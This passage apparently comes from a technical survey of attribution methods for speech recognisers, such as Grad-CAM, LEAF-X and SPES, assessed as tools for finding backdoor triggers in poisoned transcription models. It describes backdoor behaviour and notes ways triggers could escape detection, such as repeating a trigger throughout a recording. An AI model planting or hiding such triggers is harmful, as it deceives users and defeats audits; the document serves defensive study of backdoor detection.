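Their deletion test shows another drawback of using attention. The full SPES maps scored 91.3 (higher is better), the same maps reduced to time alone scored 52.9, and cross-attention scored 41.2. Most of the gap between the full maps and cross-attention therefore came from losing the frequency axis, which cross-attention does not have. This is a serious problem for an investigator when a trigger and speech occur at the same moment in different frequency bands, because cross-attention cannot separate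 them.

The case for cross-attention is mostly its speed. Papi and colleagues transcribed about three hours of English and saved the attention weights in around two and a half minutes with their smallest model. Making the SPES maps took about 27 hours on the same kind of processor. Cross-attention could be a reasonable way to screen a large collection of recordings before using a slower method on the suspicious ones.

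### Attention weighted by gradients

An attention head can give a frame a large weight without much effect on the output. One remedy is to multiply each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. Chefer, Gur and Wolf developed a method of this kind for transformers that combine images and text. It closely resembles Grad-CAM, but uses attention weights in place of feature maps.

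Ranjan and colleagues built the idea into LEAF-X, a method for speech recognisers. The full version has four steps:

1. Multiply each attention weight *a*_t by |∂ log *p*/∂*a*_t|, where *p* is the probability of the token, and rescale each head's weights to add up to 1.
2. Give each head a weight *w* = (1 − *H*/log *T*)^(1/*τ*), where *T* is the number of frames, *H* = −Σ_t *a*_t log *a*_t measures how spread out the attention is, and *τ* is a setting. Average the heads in each layer with these weights.
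3. Carry the result through the layers by attention rollout, *R*_l = Π_l *R*_l−1, where Π_l summarises the flow of attention in layer *l*.
4. Bypass the cross-attention of each layer in turn, measure how much less probable the token becomes, and give more weight to the layers where it falls most.

With four frames and *τ* = 1, a head that puts all its attention on one frame gets a weight of 1. Dividing it equally between two frames gives 0.5, and dividing it equally among all four gives 0. This favours focused heads, even if they focus on the wrong frame. A head that always attends only to the first frame, whatever the word, would also get a weight of 1, unless the gradients in the first step reduced its influence. The first step discards the sign of the gradient, so evidence against a token counts as much as evidence for it.

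LEAF-X also assumes that encoder positions match moments in the audio. It converts positions into times by multiplying them by a fixed step, as Grad-CAM effectively does when it enlarges its map. If an encoder reversed the order of the audio, the explanation would be reversed too.

On Whisper-large-v3, LEAF-X did better than raw attention on all five of Ranjan and colleagues' measures. For example, its overlap with the true word positions was 0.72, compared with 0.63 for raw attention. The contribution of the gradients is less certain. Removing them raised the deletion score from 0.45 to 0.50. Ranjan and colleagues treat lower scores as better, but they estimate that this score has a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.07 between runs.

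A more basic problem with the deletion score is that Ranjan and colleagues say lower scores are better, but their definition implies the opposite. They call the score the deletion area over the perturbation curve and define it by the drop in a token's log probability when the top-ranked frames are masked. Suppose masking the frames that one map marks lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.09, a drop of 2.3 in log probability, while masking the frames from another map lowers it only to 0.45, a drop of 0.69. The first map found the more important frames, but it gets the higher score.

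The deletion measure is probably mislabelled. Taken literally, its definition would make LEAF-X the least faithful of the eight methods compared. If the published numbers instead give the area *under* the curve of remaining probability, lower would be better. LEAF-X also ranks first on infidelity, a separate measure of the mismatch between attribution scores and actual changes in the output, for which lower is clearly better. Still, the deletion results are weak evidence until someone checks how the program calculates them.

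### Grad-CAM itself on a transcription model

Searches of arXiv and the web found no study that applied ordinary Grad-CAM to a transcription model, but they did not cover lip-reading models or older convolutional recognisers, so an example may exist. *Explaining Spectrograms in Machine Learning* calls applying activation mapping directly to speech recognition "less common", and its example is a classifier that detects oral cancer from speech.

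*Accent-Invariant Automatic Speech Recognition via Saliency-Driven Spectrogram Masking* (2025) is about transcription, but it applies Grad-CAM to a separate network that identifies accents, so the maps do not explain the recogniser's output. The researchers used the maps to mask the parts of spectrograms that revealed an accent, then trained a recogniser on both masked and unmasked speech.

The most similar work on an actual transcription model is *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models* (Krug and Stober, 2020), which studies an 11-layer, fully convolutional CTC recogniser. For each predicted letter, Krug and Stober found the moment when activation multiplied by the size of the gradient was greatest, and aligned many recordings at that moment. They then averaged the activations and faded out the parts with small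 gradients.

The resulting profiles were plausible as speech. Those for the vowels in "father" and "cat" both had a band of energy near 700 Hz, but the second band was near 1,200 Hz for "father" and 1,900 Hz for "cat". The values also fell to zero away from the central moment, which suggests that this network used mostly nearby sound. However, a profile averages many recordings, so it cannot show what produced the output for a particular one. A trigger that appeared in only a few recordings would mostly vanish from the average.

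Grad-CAM would run on a network like this, and positions would probably still match moments in the audio well, but the averaging step would cause a problem. Suppose one channel responds to the sound "s", which occurs twice in a sentence, so the channel's values are [0 3 0 0 3 0]. The score for the first letter "s" depends only on the second position, so the gradient is [0 1 0 0 0 0]. Grad-CAM averages the gradient to 1/6 and multiplies the whole channel by that, giving [0 0.5 0 0 0.5 0]. The map marks both sounds equally, although the second "s" had no effect on the first letter's score.

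This fault matters far more for a transcript than for a one-word classifier, because a sentence repeats the same sounds many times. Multiplying each activation by the gradient at its own position, as HiResCAM does, gives the correct map, [0 3 0 0 0 0]. Any adaptation of Grad-CAM to transcription should therefore start from the score of a single token, or of one word against another, and avoid averaging the gradients over time.

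An audio version of Grad-CAM would also have to replace the step that enlarges the inner layer's map to the size of the input. It could take the brightest positions in that layer and use a second set of gradients to find which audio frames they depend on. If the encoder reversed the order of the audio, this would trace a bright position near the end back to a sound near the start. A simpler option is to skip the inner layers and multiply the input by its gradient. Zeyer and colleagues found almost no difference between this and the gradient alone for timing words when they compared the sizes of the values.

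Skipping the inner layers may lose useful information. In the two-speaker test by Xu and colleagues, Grad-CAM's map followed the chosen speaker at the last block but not at the first. That network was convolutional, so its late layers could distinguish the speakers while preserving the position of each voice. In a streaming Conformer, the late layers might distinguish words best but locate them least accurately. Nobody appears to have measured both abilities in the same recogniser.

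The two-speaker test would also be an easy way to check whether positions in a transcription model still match moments in the audio. An investigator could join recordings of two different sentences, with a pause between them, and make a map for each word. If the maps for words in the first sentence highlight the second half of the audio, the encoder has probably reversed the order. If there is a delay like the streaming model's, the maps for the first sentence would extend into the pause.

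Computing time should not rule out such an adaptation. In Zeyer and colleagues' test, computing gradients for every token with Whisper-large-v3 took 277 milliseconds per second of audio, compared with 24 for the forward pass. This is slow for routine transcription but fast enough for examining a few suspicious recordings.

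## Which parts of a sound should count as input features

An attribution map made at the input avoids most of the timing problems of an encoder's inner layers. It scores each part of the recording, so researchers have to choose which units to divide the recording into. Image networks receive pixels, and people can see what a group of pixels depicts. Speech networks may receive waveforms, spectrograms or MFCCs, and researchers often group the scores into phonemes or words. Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability for Speech Models*, argue that the choice of unit limits what an explanation can reveal, however good the attribution method is.

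| Unit | Approximate number | What a map can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform sample | 16,000 a second | The moment that mattered | Which frequencies mattered |
| Frame | 100 a second | The moment that mattered, in steps of 10 milliseconds | Which of several simultaneous sounds mattered |
| Time-frequency patch | 400 to 600 a second in SPES | The moment and the frequencies | Which of two sounds in the same patch mattered |
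| MFCC | 26 per frame in DeepSpeech | The moment, and whether broad or fine features of the spectrum mattered | Which frequencies mattered |
| Phoneme | 10 to 15 a second | Which speech sounds mattered | Non-speech sounds, and cues shorter than a phoneme |
| Word | 2 or 3 a second | Which words mattered | What it was about the word that mattered |

### From samples to words

A single waveform sample means almost nothing by itself. A 100 Hz tone sampled 16,000 times a second passes through zero every 80 samples. A method that multiplies each sample by its gradient gives the samples at those crossings a score of zero, although the tone is equally loud throughout.

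In *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) examined a network that classified speakers' gender from raw waveforms. For one recording of a woman, the attribution was spread fairly evenly over the loud parts. When they converted it into frequencies, they found that the network relied on the voice's fundamental frequency, between 180 and 200 Hz, and on its harmonics.

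Adding up the scores within each frame makes a map easier to read, but it still shows only time. Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues criticise X-ASR, the framework of Wu and colleagues, on these grounds. X-ASR explains stretches of waveform, while two of the recognisers it was tested on convert the waveform into frequency-based features first. The loss can be large, as the fall in the deletion score showed when Papi and colleagues reduced SPES maps to time alone. (One test removed single cells and the other whole frames, so the difference between the tests may account for part of the drop.)

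Phonemes and words are easier to understand than smaller units. A researcher can either remove a whole word at a time and measure the effect, or score small units first and group the scores afterwards. Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues prefer to group afterwards, because recognisers process short frames and nobody knows in advance whether they rely on stretches as long as a word. A map of small-unit scores can also serve several purposes. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, a 2025 study of gender in speech translation, uses the frequency axis of its maps to find acoustic cues and the time axis to find relevant words.

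Removing whole words does make the results more repeatable when the task depends on particular words, as Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) found in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*. But when they grouped scores by word, they discarded the parts of the recording without words. Someone looking for a backdoor should keep those parts, because the trigger may be in a pause.

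Grouping by word also requires a transcript to align with the audio. If a backdoored recogniser writes "I AM HACKED" when someone says "turn on the light", aligning its output produces three meaningless word segments. The investigator needs a transcript of what the person said, from a listener or another recogniser.

Some properties of a sound have no specific location in the recording. Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues describe work by Pastor and colleagues, who tested whether pitch, speaking rate and background noise influenced a speech classifier. If a recogniser responds to fast speech, no unit in the table isolates the cause, because every part of the recording is fast.

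### Why a map over MFCCs cannot show pitch

MFCCs can be laid out in a grid like a spectrogram, but each coefficient combines all the frequency bands, so a highlighted coefficient on a Grad-CAM map doesn't identify a particular band.

Suppose a system has four bands and computes four coefficients, numbered 0 to 3, with the cosine formula given earlier. A tone adds 1 to the log energy of the top band and leaves the others alone. The four coefficients change by

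1, −0.92, 0.71 and −0.38.

A map that marks all four coefficients is correct, but it doesn't identify the top band. A tone in the bottom band would change the coefficients by 1, 0.92, 0.71 and 0.38. These changes differ from those for the top band only in sign, so a map that ignores signs could look identical for both tones.

MFCCs are easy to mistake for frequency bands. High-numbered coefficients describe fine detail across the whole spectrum, such as narrow peaks, which can occur at any pitch. *Visualizing Automatic Speech Recognition*, a study of DeepSpeech, plots attributions over 26 MFCCs, and the caption of its main illustration wrongly describes high scores for the lowest and highest coefficients as high scores at "low and high frequencies". The study also reports that adversarial recordings produced larger attributions than normal ones, especially for the highest MFCCs, but this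 doesn't show that the attack added high-pitched sound.

### Carrying the attribution back to frequency

The remedy is to treat the conversion into MFCCs as the first layers of the network and continue the attribution through them. The grouping into mel bands and the cosine transform are both matrix multiplications. *A Monaural Speech Enhancement Method for Robust Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (2019) builds them into a network as linear layers, and *Learnable MFCCs for Speaker Verification* (2021) does the same for the earlier steps, including the conversion from waveform to spectrum. Gradients can therefore pass back to the recording. *Fixed Inter-Neuron Covariability Induces Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses such gradients to compute adversarial changes to the original audio of a keyword classifier that takes MFCCs.

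For gradients, the step from coefficients to bands is the chain rule. If *g*_n is the derivative of the score with respect to coefficient *n*, the derivative with respect to the log energy of band *m* is

Σ_n *g*_n · cos(π*n*(*m* − ½)/*M*).

Suppose the classifier's score for "off" is the log energy of the top band. Its gradients with respect to the MFCCs are 0.25, −0.46, 0.35 and −0.19, so the score seems to depend on every band. The formula converts these to gradients of 0, 0, 0 and 1 for the four bands, which show the tone's frequency again.

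Most systems keep only some of the coefficients; the adversarial-robustness study, for example, keeps 16 of 128. If the classifier in the example has only the first two coefficients, with gradients of 0.25 and −0.46, the bands get values of −0.18, 0.07, 0.43 and 0.68. The map is now blurred, but it is accurate, because this classifier cannot fully separate the top two bands and a tone in the third band would also raise its score for "off".

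A derivative map depends on whether the calculation stops at each band's log energy or continues back to its energy *E*. The derivative with respect to *E* is the derivative with respect to log *E*, divided by *E*. If two bands both have a log derivative of 0.5 but have energies of 1 and 0.001, their energy derivatives are 0.5 and 500, so a map of raw energy derivatives would be brightest where the recording is almost silent. Stopping at the log energies, or multiplying each energy derivative by the energy, avoids this.

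Each band's score can then be assigned to the frequencies the band covers. *Densely Connected CNNs for Bird Audio Detection* (2018) does this with 56 bands, then multiplies the result by the ordinary spectrogram so that a listener can hear the marked sound. *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (2024) instead trains a second network to produce a mask for the ordinary spectrogram, then converts the masked sound into whatever features the classifier needs. A perturbation method can do the same without derivatives, by changing the recording before the program computes the MFCCs.

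Grad-CAM produces its map at an inner layer, so applying the remedy here requires the second set of gradients suggested earlier, this time computed back to the spectrum.

### Frequencies for a network that takes waveforms

Vielhaben and colleagues solved the same problem for networks that receive raw waveforms. They put a "virtual inspection layer" in front of the network. This layer converts the waveform into frequencies and then back into the same waveform, so the network needs no retraining and gives the same output, but an attribution method can explain that output in terms of frequencies.

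Write each sample as a sum of waves, *x*_n = Σ_k *w*_k(*n*), where *w*_k(*n*) is the part that frequency *k* contributes to sample *n*. If the attribution of sample *n* is *c*_n · *x*_n, the attribution of frequency *k* is

*R*_k = Σ_n *c*_n · *w*_k(*n*).

The frequency scores add up to the same total as the sample scores. With short windows, the method gives a map over both time and frequency.

One of their experiments closely resembles a backdoor. They trained a network to recognise spoken digits after adding pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, to every recording of "zero". The network then classified 98% of noisy recordings as "zero", whatever the digit. In the map over time, the only visible difference from a normal network was some attribution at the start and end of the recording, where nobody was speaking. In the frequency map, most of the attribution lay below 50 Hz,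 which clearly showed that the noise was the cause.

The noise was present throughout each recording, which suits a frequency map. Short sounds are harder, because a short window measures frequency less precisely. Neighbouring frequencies are 4 Hz apart in a 250-millisecond window and 40 Hz apart in a 25-millisecond window. Vielhaben and colleagues tested the effect of window length on artificial signals made of known tones. When the window covered the whole signal, 94% of the positive attribution fell on the right frequencies, but this dropped to 67% with windows a quarter as long and 36% with windows a tenth as long. It would make sense to compare maps with several window lengths to find both the time and the pitch of a brief trigger.

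### Bubble noise and SPES

Gradient maps score every cell of a spectrogram separately. Perturbation methods need larger units, because removing one cell out of thousands hardly changes the output. Mandel's bubble noise technique, an early example, covers the spectrogram with noise except in randomly placed bubbles. After many trials, it correlates the recogniser's success on each word with the amount of noise at each position. Positions where noise tends to make the recogniser miss a word get high scores for that word.

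The bubbles all have the same size and shape, so they cut across the patterns in speech. A bubble may cover half of a vowel's formant and part of the noise beside it. SPES, the method of Fucci and colleagues, uses patches that follow the sound instead. It works as follows:

1. A clustering program from image processing divides the spectrogram into patches of neighbouring cells with similar energy. It does this at three scales, with 400, 500 and 600 patches per second of audio.
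2. SPES masks each patch with a probability of one half and runs the recogniser on the result. It repeats this 20,000 times with new random choices.
3. For every token of the original transcript, it measures how far the masking shifted the prediction, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the earlier text held fixed.
4. Each cell's score is the average divergence over the runs in which SPES masked that cell: *S* = Σ_i *r*_i(1 − *M*_i) / Σ_i (1 − *M*_i). Here *r*_i is the divergence in run *i*, and *M*_i is 0 if the cell was masked and 1 if not.
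5. SPES makes a second map for the earlier tokens. It leaves the audio alone, replaces each token's vector with zeros with a probability of 0.4, and averages over 2,000 runs.
6. It rescales both maps so that one figure can show them together.

Fucci and colleagues compute the two maps in separate runs because there are far fewer earlier tokens than audio patches. When they masked both at once, the changes to the text obscured the effect of the audio, and the best deletion score on validation recordings fell from 94.5 to 83.7.

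Before rescaling, only the differences between the patches' average scores are meaningful. Suppose removing a recording's trigger patch always gives a divergence of 2, and removing any other patch has no effect. The trigger scores 2, but every other patch still scores about 1, because the trigger is also missing in half of the runs in which that patch is missing.

Masking many patches at once also helps with redundant evidence. If the recording contains two copies of the trigger and either is enough, removing only one changes nothing. In SPES, the divergence is 2 only when both are missing, so each copy scores 1 and an irrelevant patch scores 0.5. But with ten copies, all ten are missing in only about one run in 1,000, so each copy scores 0.004 and an irrelevant patch scores 0.002. Random variation across thousands of patches could easily hide that difference. Attacks on transcription that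 repeat a trigger through the whole recording would cause this problem.

Patch size also depends on the length of the recording. The spectrograms have 100 frames a second and 80 bands, so at the usual settings a patch averages 13 to 20 cells. To keep the number of combinations manageable, SPES stops increasing the number of patches once a recording is longer than 7.5 seconds, so patches in a 30-second recording are four times as large as in a 7.5-second one. If an investigator suspects a short trigger, cutting a long recording into shorter pieces should give a finer map, provided the pieces still produce the suspicious output.

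### How well SPES does and what it costs

Fucci and colleagues compared SPES with an improved version of bubble noise, which used the same divergence score, and with a method that masks single cells at random. They removed the top-ranked cells 5% at a time and measured the word error rate, capped at 100%. The deletion score is the area under the resulting error-rate curve, and higher is better. The size score is lower when a map concentrates on fewer cells.

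| Method | Runs | Deletion score | Size score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble noise | 1,000 | 65.02 | 36.92 |
| Single cells | 20,000 | 71.39 | 47.85 |
| SPES | 20,000 | 92.54 | 29.71 |
| SPES with a regular grid | 20,000 | 90.73 | 33.31 |
| SPES, usual patches | 1,000 | 75.22 | 39.54 |
| SPES, larger patches | 1,000 | 79.71 | 26.91 |

Grouping cells into patches seems to matter more than making the patches follow the sound's energy, which Fucci and colleagues call crucial. In the table, a regular grid scores 19 points more than single cells, and following the energy adds less than 2. With only 1,000 runs, larger patches do better than smaller ones, probably because each has a bigger effect and chance matters less. A rough grid is therefore a reasonable start for adapting the method, although energy-following patches give more compact maps.

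SPES beat bubble noise even with the same number of runs, but the deletion test favours SPES because it removes cells the same way SPES does when making its maps, by setting them to average energy. Bubble noise instead measures the effect of covering a cell with noise. Repeating the test with noise as the replacement would make the comparison fairer.

Both methods are slow. Running bubble noise 1,000 times takes about as long as running SPES 20,000 times, and SPES took six to eight days for the largest model that Papi and colleagues tested, which has 878 million parameters. The time also grows with the square of the recording's length, so a 20-second recording takes about four times as long as a 10-second one. This is acceptable for a handful of suspicious recordings, but not for screening a large collection.

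### The cues a recogniser uses for vowels, fricatives and stops

Researchers can use a map over time and frequency to examine whether a recogniser relies on the same cues as people. In *Echoes of Phonetics* (2025), Fucci, Gaido and colleagues used SPES to explain an encoder-decoder recogniser's output on 2,191 recordings of read English that it transcribed without errors. They kept the highest-scoring 3% of cells in each map and compared them with the phoneme boundaries supplied with the recordings.

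First they measured how much of each phoneme's duration contained at least one marked cell. For vowels, this coverage was nearly always close to 100%. It varied more for fricatives, which speakers make by forcing air through a narrow gap, and was higher for hissing ones such as "s" and "sh" than for "f" and "v". Stops such as "p", "t" and "k" begin with a closure, usually almost silent, followed by a burst of air. The marked cells covered much more of the burst than of the closure.

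They then checked how often the marked cells included a frequency that phoneticians consider important. For vowels, these were the first four formants. For the other sounds, it was the loudest frequency in the middle of a fricative or at the start of a burst.

| Sound | Frequency | Match, men (%) | Match, women (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels (average) | First formant | 71.4 | 64.8 |
| Vowels (average) | Second formant | 73.7 | 72.4 |
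| Vowels (average) | Third formant | 46.5 | 47.2 |
| Vowels (average) | Fourth formant | 28.9 | 29.1 |
| "sh" | Loudest | 76.4 | 75.1 |
| "s" | Loudest | 48.5 | 54.5 |
| "f" | Loudest | 20.3 | 8.4 |
| "t" | Loudest | 72.5 | 78.7 |
| "p" | Loudest | 22.1 | 22.0 |

The first two formants also matter most to human listeners, so the recogniser seems to use broadly the same information about vowels. Results varied widely around the average, however. The first formant matched in 94.5% of cases for the vowel in "father" when men spoke, but in only 42.7% for the vowel in "see".

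The low figures are harder to interpret, because the paper gives no match rate for randomly placed cells. Suppose a word takes up a tenth of the recording and all the marked cells fall within it. The marked cells, which are 3% of the recording, then make up 30% of the word's cells, and a frequency chosen at random would match 30% of the time. The fourth formant's 29% could therefore be chance. The 8.4% for "f" doesn't show that the recogniser ignores "f", because the sound's energy is spread so evenly across frequencies that the loudest one is nearly arbitrary.

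An investigator can compare a suspicious map with results like these. If the map for a vowel concentrates on a narrow band at 7 kHz, far above the vowel's first two formants, the investigator has reason to listen to that band or remove it. The comparison would not help with a trigger within the normal range of the speech cues. The results also cover only correctly transcribed speech, and a recogniser may use different cues when it makes mistakes.

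Krug and Stober's gradient-adjusted neuron activation profiles gave similar results for vowels without removing any sound. Unlike the profiles, SPES can explain a single recording, but it has to replace the sound it removes with something else.

### What to put in place of removed sound

No replacement for part of a sound is completely neutral. Even silence, which Shen and colleagues used as the reference for three of their four methods, can carry information. For example, "slit" and "split" differ partly by a short silent gap before the "l". Replacing that gap with silence changes nothing, so a map made this way would assign it no importance, even if the recogniser depended on it.

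SPES masks a patch by setting its cells to zero, which represents average energy because its recogniser normalises each spectrogram. Masking therefore makes a silent gap louder, so the method can detect the gap's importance. This makes the finding about closures in *Echoes of Phonetics* more convincing, because their low coverage was not inevitable. However, masking barely changes a cell that is already close to the average, so that cell gets little credit whatever its role.

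Noise covers up sound, as it often does in real recordings, but it can also add evidence, since a burst of noise resembles "s" or "f". The amount of noise matters too. Fucci and colleagues got better results from their version of bubble noise when the noise matched the intensity range of the speech than when they used white noise at various fixed levels.

Replacing part of a sound with something absent from the training data can by itself change the network's output. Setting a stretch of waveform to zero makes its log energy extremely low, far below that of a quiet room, and the abrupt edges add energy at many frequencies. Vielhaben and colleagues warn that such artefacts can lower a network's confidence even when no useful information is lost. They add that the effect may differ between time and frequency, so a steeper fall in confidence for one does not prove that its units are better.

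Suppose the network reacts badly to perfect silence, so that silencing 50 milliseconds of a recording gives a divergence of 0.6 at the trigger and 0.5 anywhere else. The trigger barely stands out. If a gentler replacement, used with the same recording and network, gives 0.6 at the trigger and 0.05 elsewhere, the trigger is obvious.

Fucci and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing a replacement that their recogniser saw in training. SpecAugment, a common training technique, sets parts of the spectrogram to zero so that the network learns to cope without them. This is a good reason to use zero with that recogniser, where it stands for average energy. But SpecAugment removes whole blocks of time or frequency, while SPES removes about half of the spectrogram in small scattered patches, so the result still looks unlike the training data. For another recogniser, zero may stand for a different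 energy. Whisper writes text even for silent clips, so an investigator should check how a model responds to the replacement alone.

MFCCs make the problem worse. In the four-band example, setting one coefficient to zero changes the energy in every band, which does not correspond to removing any sound. Replacing the coefficient with a typical value instead is not necessarily safer, as the median values in the DeepSpeech study suggest.

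The practical solution is to use more than one replacement and to apply each one to regions of the same size elsewhere in the recording. A region that matters whether it is replaced with silence, average energy or noise is a much stronger candidate than one that matters only with silence. It also helps to read the new transcript, not just measure the size of the change. An artefact will usually garble the words or leave them unchanged, so it is an unlikely explanation if removing one small region corrects "allowed" to "denied", the word the person said.

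## How to test whether an attribution map is right

Besides being faithful and plausible, an attribution method can be reliable, which means it gives similar results when repeated under similar conditions. None of these properties guarantees another. For example, a program that always marks the loudest frames of a recording is reliable, and often plausible because the loudest frames are usually vowels, but it is faithful only to a model that relies on loudness.

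*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) summarises Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. They argue that researchers need human judgement to evaluate plausibility but not faithfulness. Faithfulness is still hard to measure, because nobody can look up the true reasons for an output. Researchers use indirect measures that rest on different assumptions, and the conclusions they support can vary between tasks and models, according to the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

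Comparing several attribution methods does not show whether a map is right, because the methods can disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It also cites a proof that no attribution method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties, so some disagreement is unavoidable.

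Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021), in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, give an audio example of explanations that were plausible but not faithful. They used LIME to explain the outputs of a convolutional network that detects singing in music. They drew shapes on spectrograms of music without singing until the network classified it as singing. LIME marked the drawings, and most people who saw the maps would probably have trusted it.

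Then they changed the network's answer with alterations meant to be too small for people to notice. In one test they altered only one of the 20 segments into which LIME divided each spectrogram, so they knew which segment had changed the answer. LIME picked that segment for fewer than half of the excerpts. LIME also reports how well its linear model fits the network, but the fit was only slightly better when LIME had found the right segment, so a user could not have relied on it to tell when LIME was wrong.

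This test may understate LIME's accuracy. The network labels an excerpt "singing" when its output is above 0.51. Suppose an excerpt scores 0.49, mostly because of a violin that resembles a voice, and altering another segment adds 0.05. The alteration changes the label, but the violin contributes more to the score, so a map that ranks the violin first is correct about the score. A backdoor's trigger usually has a much larger effect, so this mismatch is less likely in a backdoor test.

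### Deletion and insertion

The insertion test is the reverse of the deletion test. It starts from a blank input, restores the top-ranked parts first and measures how quickly the score rises. Roughly, deletion tests whether the top-ranked parts are necessary for the output, and insertion tests whether they are sufficient.

A map can do well on insertion but poorly on deletion. Suppose a recording contains two copies of a trigger, and either copy is enough to produce "off". One map marks both copies, while another marks one copy and a harmless breath. Both maps do well on insertion, because restoring a single copy produces "off", but only the map that marks both copies does well on deletion. Insertion is also harder to use with transcription models. Whisper, for example, writes text even for silent clips, so the test may start from an invented sentence.

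Both tests favour attribution methods that remove sound in the same way as the test. Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, compared four methods on a network that detects machine faults from sound. They blanked one of five frequency bands at a time and measured the change in the network's output. They then calculated the rank correlation between these changes and each method's scores for the bands.

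The tests covered Grad-CAM and three other methods. Occlusion blanks one small patch of the input at a time. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

| Method | Overall correlation | Range across 14 types of machine |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 | 0.529 to 0.976 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | −0.253 to 0.922 |
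| Integrated gradients | 0.530 | 0.353 to 0.949 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.400 | 0.090 to 0.751 |

Occlusion does on a small scale what the test does on a large one, and Buck and colleagues acknowledge that this gives it an advantage. Grad-CAM had no such advantage, so its unevenness is more informative than its rank. It did very well on toy cars, but on toy trains it tended to give higher scores to bands that mattered less. (Some of the printed significance values are hard to believe. For band saws, a correlation of 0.090 has a smaller p-value than one of 0.640.)

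A test can also miss a method's errors if both work the same way. If a trigger has redundant copies in two frequency bands, removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged. Occlusion therefore scores both bands as unimportant, and a test that removes one band at a time wrongly appears to confirm those scores.

Removing parts of an input makes it unlike the training data, so some researchers retrain the model on the damaged inputs. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, object that the test then measures a different model. They add that the shape of the removed area can leak information. In a spectrogram, holes cut along a vowel's formants would still show where the formants were.

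Deletion tests can also contradict tests based on known locations. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, generated sequences of ten drum hits and trained a network to count the kicks. SHAP was the best method when they masked the top-ranked segments and measured the fall in the score, but the worst when they checked whether those segments contained the kicks.

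They trust the locations more, partly because the best method came close to a perfect location score when they counted only the first 0.25 seconds of each kick, which contain most of its energy. However, the location test assumes the network uses only the kicks.

Bolaños and colleagues also criticise deletion tests for giving high scores to maps that mark "suppressors". These are parts of the input that carry no evidence for the answer but help the model interpret the rest, such as a pause it uses to estimate background noise. This is hardly a fault if the goal is to learn what the model relies on, because it does rely on the pause.

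### Whether the map depends on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simpler check. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working backwards, and made the heatmaps again. If a heatmap hardly changes, it cannot explain what the network learned. They also compared maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels.

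Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed. Guided Grad-CAM failed, as did guided backpropagation, which gives it its fine detail. This weakens the evidence that people can read Grad-CAM's maps, because the crowdsourced test in the original Grad-CAM paper used Guided Grad-CAM. Later work by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, which Shen and colleagues cite, showed that some gradient-based methods do not depend on the weights of later layers.

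Yang and colleagues object to the check because randomising a network changes the function the map is supposed to explain. This is a good reason not to use the check to rank methods by accuracy, but a weaker objection to its original purpose, which was to find maps that stay the same when the function changes.

Passing the check is only weak evidence that a map is right. Grad-CAM passed it, yet in the dead-zone experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues it marked animals that could not affect the output. The check is still worth running on a speech recogniser, because a map that follows the loud parts of a recording even after randomisation mostly shows loudness.

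### Whether repeated training gives the same map

Testing reliability does not require knowing the right answer. Shen and colleagues trained wav2vec2, a network pretrained on unlabelled speech, nine times on each of three tasks, changing only the random seed. The tasks were identifying the speaker's gender, identifying which of 40 people was speaking, and working out the intent of a spoken command. An intent consists of an action, an object and a location, which the researchers scored separately. Accuracy was at least 99% on every task.

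They applied four attribution methods to the trained networks: plain gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and feature ablation, which removes one part of the input at a time. They explained the outputs in terms of the waveform, the spectrogram and the vectors from wav2vec2's convolutional layers. Those layers stayed fixed during training, so all nine networks received identical vectors.

Shen and colleagues compared the maps from nine networks in all 36 possible pairs. For each pair, they took the top 20% of positions in each map and calculated the share that the two maps had in common. Identical maps would share 100% of these positions, and random maps about 20%.

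Agreement was below 60% for most combinations of method and input. Integrated gradients was generally the most reliable method, but its agreement did not exceed 50% on most tasks. At 50%, two maps of 100 frames would share 10 of their top 20 frames. The highest median, about 70%, came from integrated gradients on the gender task with the convolutional vectors, but agreement there varied widely between pairs.

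LIME was barely better than chance in most cases, possibly in part because Shen and colleagues divided the audio so finely. With 10-millisecond pieces, a three-second command has 300 pieces. Praher and colleagues used 8,192 random trials to get stable results with only 20 pieces.

Neither summing the scores within each frame nor averaging them within each word helped. Agreement on intents still never exceeded 60%, although averaging should smooth out small differences. Shen and colleagues found considerably higher agreement only when they removed whole words and measured the effect directly, and only for intents. Agreement was still lower for locations than for actions and objects. The researchers suggest that intents depend on particular words, while the cues to gender and identity are spread over the whole recording.

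Low agreement counts against a method only if the nine networks use the same features. Shen and colleagues state this as an assumption and support it by measuring agreement between the networks' answers with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa was at least 0.983 over all test recordings. Over the recordings that at least one network got wrong, it was 0.677 for identity, 0.520 to 0.602 for the parts of an intent, and 0.356 for gender.

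High accuracy is weak evidence that two networks use the same features. One network could recognise gender from pitch and another from formants, and they would agree about nearly every speaker. They would disagree mainly about people whose pitch suggests one gender and whose formants suggest the other, and those recordings would be among the errors. In the backdoor experiments by Koffas and colleagues, the poisoned and clean networks were almost equally accurate on clean recordings, but only the poisoned one responded to the trigger tone.

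However, the low kappa for errors does not refute the assumption. Selecting only recordings that at least one network got wrong excludes every case where all nine were right, which lowers kappa regardless of which features the networks use.

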